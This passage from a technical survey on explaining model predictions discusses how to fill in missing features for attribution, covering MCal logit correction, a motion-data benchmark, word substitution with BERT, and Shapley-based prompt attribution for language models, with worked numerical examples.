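The correction, called MCal, works on the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the vector of logits for a blanked input, MCal replaces it with

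$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are fitted so that the corrected output for a blanked input predicts the class the model chose for the complete input. The model itself stays the same. For example, if blanking half a scan typically lowers the "tumor" logit by 2, the correction can add 2 back. The bias depends on how much is missing, so the recommended approach is to fit a separate correction for each level, such as 10% or 20% of the features.

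MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. On one of the image datasets, it reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. For a model with two equally common classes, that would mean its predictions shifted from a 22–78 split to about 43–57. Filling gaps with the average color left a bias of 0.097. Adapting a vision transformer to ignore the missing patches, much as Jain and colleagues recommend, left a bias of 0.150. MCal often did better than retraining the model, though retraining was best on the brain scans. MCal did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

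Some of this success is built in, because fitting $b$ makes the average corrected probability of each class on blanked inputs equal to that class's frequency on complete inputs, and the bias measures nearly the same thing. The scores are also noisy. On one tabular dataset, the uncorrected model and the "replacement" method scored 0.102 and 0.144, even though both fill gaps in tables with column averages. MCal scored 0.00002 there, so its advantage is not just noise. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP also ranked features better for the corrected model, in that the top-ranked features alone came closer to preserving its original confidence.

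MCal resembles the surrogate models described earlier, but it uses the model's logits for the blanked input rather than the known features, so it can't recover information that those logits have lost. If black patches make a network give the same logits to two different animals, no choice of $W$ and $b$ can separate them. MCal takes little compute to fit, with only 6 parameters for two classes, but 1,000 classes require about a million parameters and bring a risk of overfitting. The comparison did not include any conditional draws, so it doesn't show whether MCal or conditional sampling gives better explanations.

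### Body movement

A recording of a person walking gives the position of each joint in every frame. If a marginal draw takes the knee's position from another recording, the thigh may double in length. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) built a benchmark in *MotionBench-XAI* to test whether more realistic replacements give better explanations of such data.

One study of motion recordings grouped the features by time window, by joint, or by both, rather than computing a Shapley value for every coordinate in every frame. Grouping by both gives 68 cells for a walking recording with 17 joints and 4 windows. The replacement values for absent features included zeros, averages, marginal draws and draws from similar recordings. The study also used three conditional methods: the formulas for normally distributed features, an autoencoder, and flow matching, a generative model that gradually turns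 random noise into realistic data.

Five synthetic datasets had known distributions, so the researchers could calculate the correct attributions for each trained classifier. Their main error measure is 1 minus the correlation between the estimated and correct attributions, so 0 is perfect. The table shows results for two datasets that imitate a human skeleton. In the second, the movement is also periodic, as in walking.

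| Replacement values | Skeleton, by window | Skeleton, by joint | Skeleton, by cell | Periodic, by window | Periodic, by joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Similar recordings | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Flow matching | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Normal formulas | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
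| Exact conditional draws | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

On the first skeleton, the autoencoder had a clear advantage for windows, a smaller one for joints and none for cells. It failed badly on the windows of the periodic data. According to the paper, this is because each window of a periodic movement contains the same information, so all windows deserve equal credit and cannot be ranked. But exact conditional draws scored 0.22 there, so the windows must differ somewhat, and the other conditional methods were not accurate enough to detect the differences.

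These scores don't show that conditional explanations are better than marginal ones, because the benchmark compares marginal draws with the exact marginal attributions and conditional draws with the exact conditional ones. The choice of target can change a method's score. On the windows of another dataset, where every feature averages zero, filling gaps with zeros has an error of 0.00 against the marginal target but 0.25 against the conditional one. The method that uses similar recordings is meant to approximate conditional draws, but the benchmark judges it against the marginal target, so its poor scores are not good evidence against it.

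The benchmark's targets also differ from the value functions used so far, because the benchmark averages the replacement values and runs the model once on the result, instead of averaging the model's outputs over the draws. Suppose a hidden foot is equally likely to be one unit in front of the body or one unit behind it, and the model outputs the square of that distance. The conditional expectation of the output is 1, but the average position is 0, so the benchmark's value is 0. Averaging realistic poses can also produce an unrealistic one, with both feet under the body in mid-stride.

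The autoencoder beat exact conditional draws on the first skeleton's windows (0.16 against 0.20), probably because its draws vary too little. Each method averages only five draws, and with so few, less varied draws can give an average closer to the true one than exact draws do.

The benchmark also covers three real datasets, where the right attributions are unknown. Faithfulness correlation measures how closely the total attribution of the hidden groups matches the fall in the model's output. PlayerAOPC removes the highest-ranked groups first and records the average fall. Higher scores are better on both measures, but the two often rank the methods differently. For two models that rate the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk, marginal draws had the best faithfulness by time window (0.96 and 0.95, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for the autoencoder), while filling with averages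 had the best PlayerAOPC. On the time windows of heart recordings, marginal draws again had the best faithfulness, but their PlayerAOPC was 0.18, compared with 0.59 for the autoencoder.

Both measures fill the gaps with each method's own replacement values, so a method can score well because those values change the output predictably. Papillon and colleagues advise using a generative model only after checking that it reconstructs hidden parts well, which seems right given how badly the autoencoder did on periodic windows.

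### One missing word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a sentence describes a party, and gives 0.95 to "She lit the birthday candles on the cake". To find the credit for "birthday", one can delete it, put in a random word, or draw a word that fits the rest of the sentence. The outputs might be:

| Treatment of "birthday" | Resulting sentence | Output | Credit |
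|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | She lit the candles on the cake | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Random word | She lit the invoice candles on the cake | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Conditional draw, 96% of the time | She lit the birthday candles on the cake | 0.95 | |
| Conditional draw, 4% of the time | She lit the scented candles on the cake | 0.70 | |
| Average of conditional draws | | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The random word doesn't fit its context, and much of the fall in the output may come from the resulting nonsense. The conditional draw does fit, but it is usually the same word that was removed, so "birthday" gets almost no credit. If the original word has conditional probability $p$, a different word is drawn only with probability $1 - p$, so the original word's credit can't exceed $1 - p$, however much the classifier relies on it.

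This limit applies when only one word is missing. A Shapley value also includes cases where "birthday" is added before "candles" and "cake". The word is much harder to guess in those cases, so it can receive more credit.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of average for text. It used BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, to find likely substitutes and their probabilities. In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, which made the comma look important. With BERT's substitutes, the classifier's output was 0.977 for "a" and 0.457 for "not", but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002. Averaging over likely tokens therefore correctly gives the comma very little credit.

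In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found the opposite problem with predictable words. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives the missing word "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word gets practically no credit. It still got none after the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers. Across three datasets, BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time.

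Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the original evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues had tested it by replacing the highest-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and measuring how fast the output fell. This test favors a method that also uses BERT. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, the method did worse than attribution by simple deletion. Four other kinds of test gave no evidence that it was better.

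Realistic substitutes matter more when many words are missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, but deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26. Replacing the words LIME deletes with words predicted by BERT gave a small but consistent improvement in tests that involved retraining the classifier, though the explanations agreed slightly less with human judgments. Shapley coalitions also leave out half the words on average, so the LIME result is probably a better guide to them than the single-word result.

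### Masking a word

A third option is to put a special mask token in the gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this, for example by masking "green" in "He is a green hand", and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artifacts. Whether this holds depends on the model's training. Kim and colleagues rejected the mask token for their classifiers because it had not appeared when the classifiers were trained on their task.

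A mask has a clear meaning for diffusion language models, which learn to generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as a baseline because such a model has learned to treat it as "no information". Ordinary language models, which generate one token after another, have no such baseline. If a diffusion model had learned its task perfectly, its prediction for one token with others masked would be the probability given only the visible tokens. This is already the conditional average, so there would be no need to sample replacements.

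### Using a language model's own probabilities

An ordinary language model can still provide a conditional average, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use these probabilities to score each token of a prompt by how much it contributes to the response. Let $r$ be the response, $p$ the prompt, and $p_w$ the same prompt with token $w$ in the position being scored. The score is

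$$A = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_w B(w)\,\Pr(r \mid p_w)},$$

where $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. The sum covers the model's whole vocabulary.

The difficulty is that a language model predicts each token only from the ones before it, while $B(w)$ also depends on the ones after it. Bayes' rule solves this:

$$B(w) \propto \Pr(w \mid \text{earlier tokens}) \times \Pr(\text{later tokens} \mid \text{earlier tokens}, w).$$

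Both factors are probabilities that the model can provide. Suppose the prompt is "She lit the birthday candles on the", the response is "cake", and only three words could replace "birthday":

| Word $w$ | Probability after "She lit the" | Probability that "candles on the" follows | $B(w)$ | Probability of "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthday | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.599 | 0.80 |
| scented | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.399 | 0.05 |
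| gas | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

"Gas" is the most likely word after "She lit the", but it rarely comes before "candles", so its final weight is only 0.002. The average probability of "cake" is $0.599 \times 0.80 + 0.399 \times 0.05 + 0.002 \times 0.10 = 0.50$, and the score for "birthday" is $\ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47$.

By Bayes' rule, the score is also the logarithm of the factor by which the response multiplies the probability of the original token. Once "cake" is also known, the probability of "birthday" rises from 0.60 to 0.96, and $\ln(0.96/0.60)$ is again 0.47. Since no probability can exceed 1, the score can't exceed $-\log B$ for that token. A word that the rest of the prompt makes nearly certain must therefore score close to zero or below, so the method shares input marginalization's weakness with predictable words.

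The paper's experiments fit this. The researchers tested eight small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. Most tokens that scored near zero had few plausible replacements. Two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had more low-scoring tokens with many plausible replacements, which the researchers interpret as a sign of poor training. Newer models also had exceptions. In a prompt about a police officer examining clues, "police" scored near zero even though a Llama model assigned higher probabilities to "customs" and "security" in its place.

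In the paper's comparison with five other attribution methods, the scores were usually better or about as good. But they take a lot of computation. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the model has to process 5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most likely replacements, as Kim and colleagues did.

### Removing parts of a prompt

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses only the text of the model's answers, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. The method deletes parts of the prompt, queries the model again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Unlike the token scores above, the result can be a full Shapley value, computed over every combination of parts. In the paper's example, the prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the most likely disease, and each symptom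 is a feature. The baseline is an empty string.

Language model output is usually partly random, so asking twice about the same symptoms can give two different answers. In the Shapley calculation, each coalition's value appears several times, with plus and minus signs that should cancel. If the values come from different answers, they don't cancel, and the attributions may not add up to the total that the efficiency axiom requires. Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it fixes this, and for ten symptoms it cuts the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. Reusing answers also hides how much they vary, which Naudot and colleagues acknowledge could mislead users.

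Deleting a symptom from a list leaves a natural prompt but can change its meaning. A list that omits fever suggests that the patient has no fever, whereas fever is supposed to be unknown when computing a Shapley value without it. Conditional sampling would instead complete each list with symptoms that often occur alongside the known ones and average the model's answers. With 20 draws per coalition, ten symptoms would take about 20,000 model calls.
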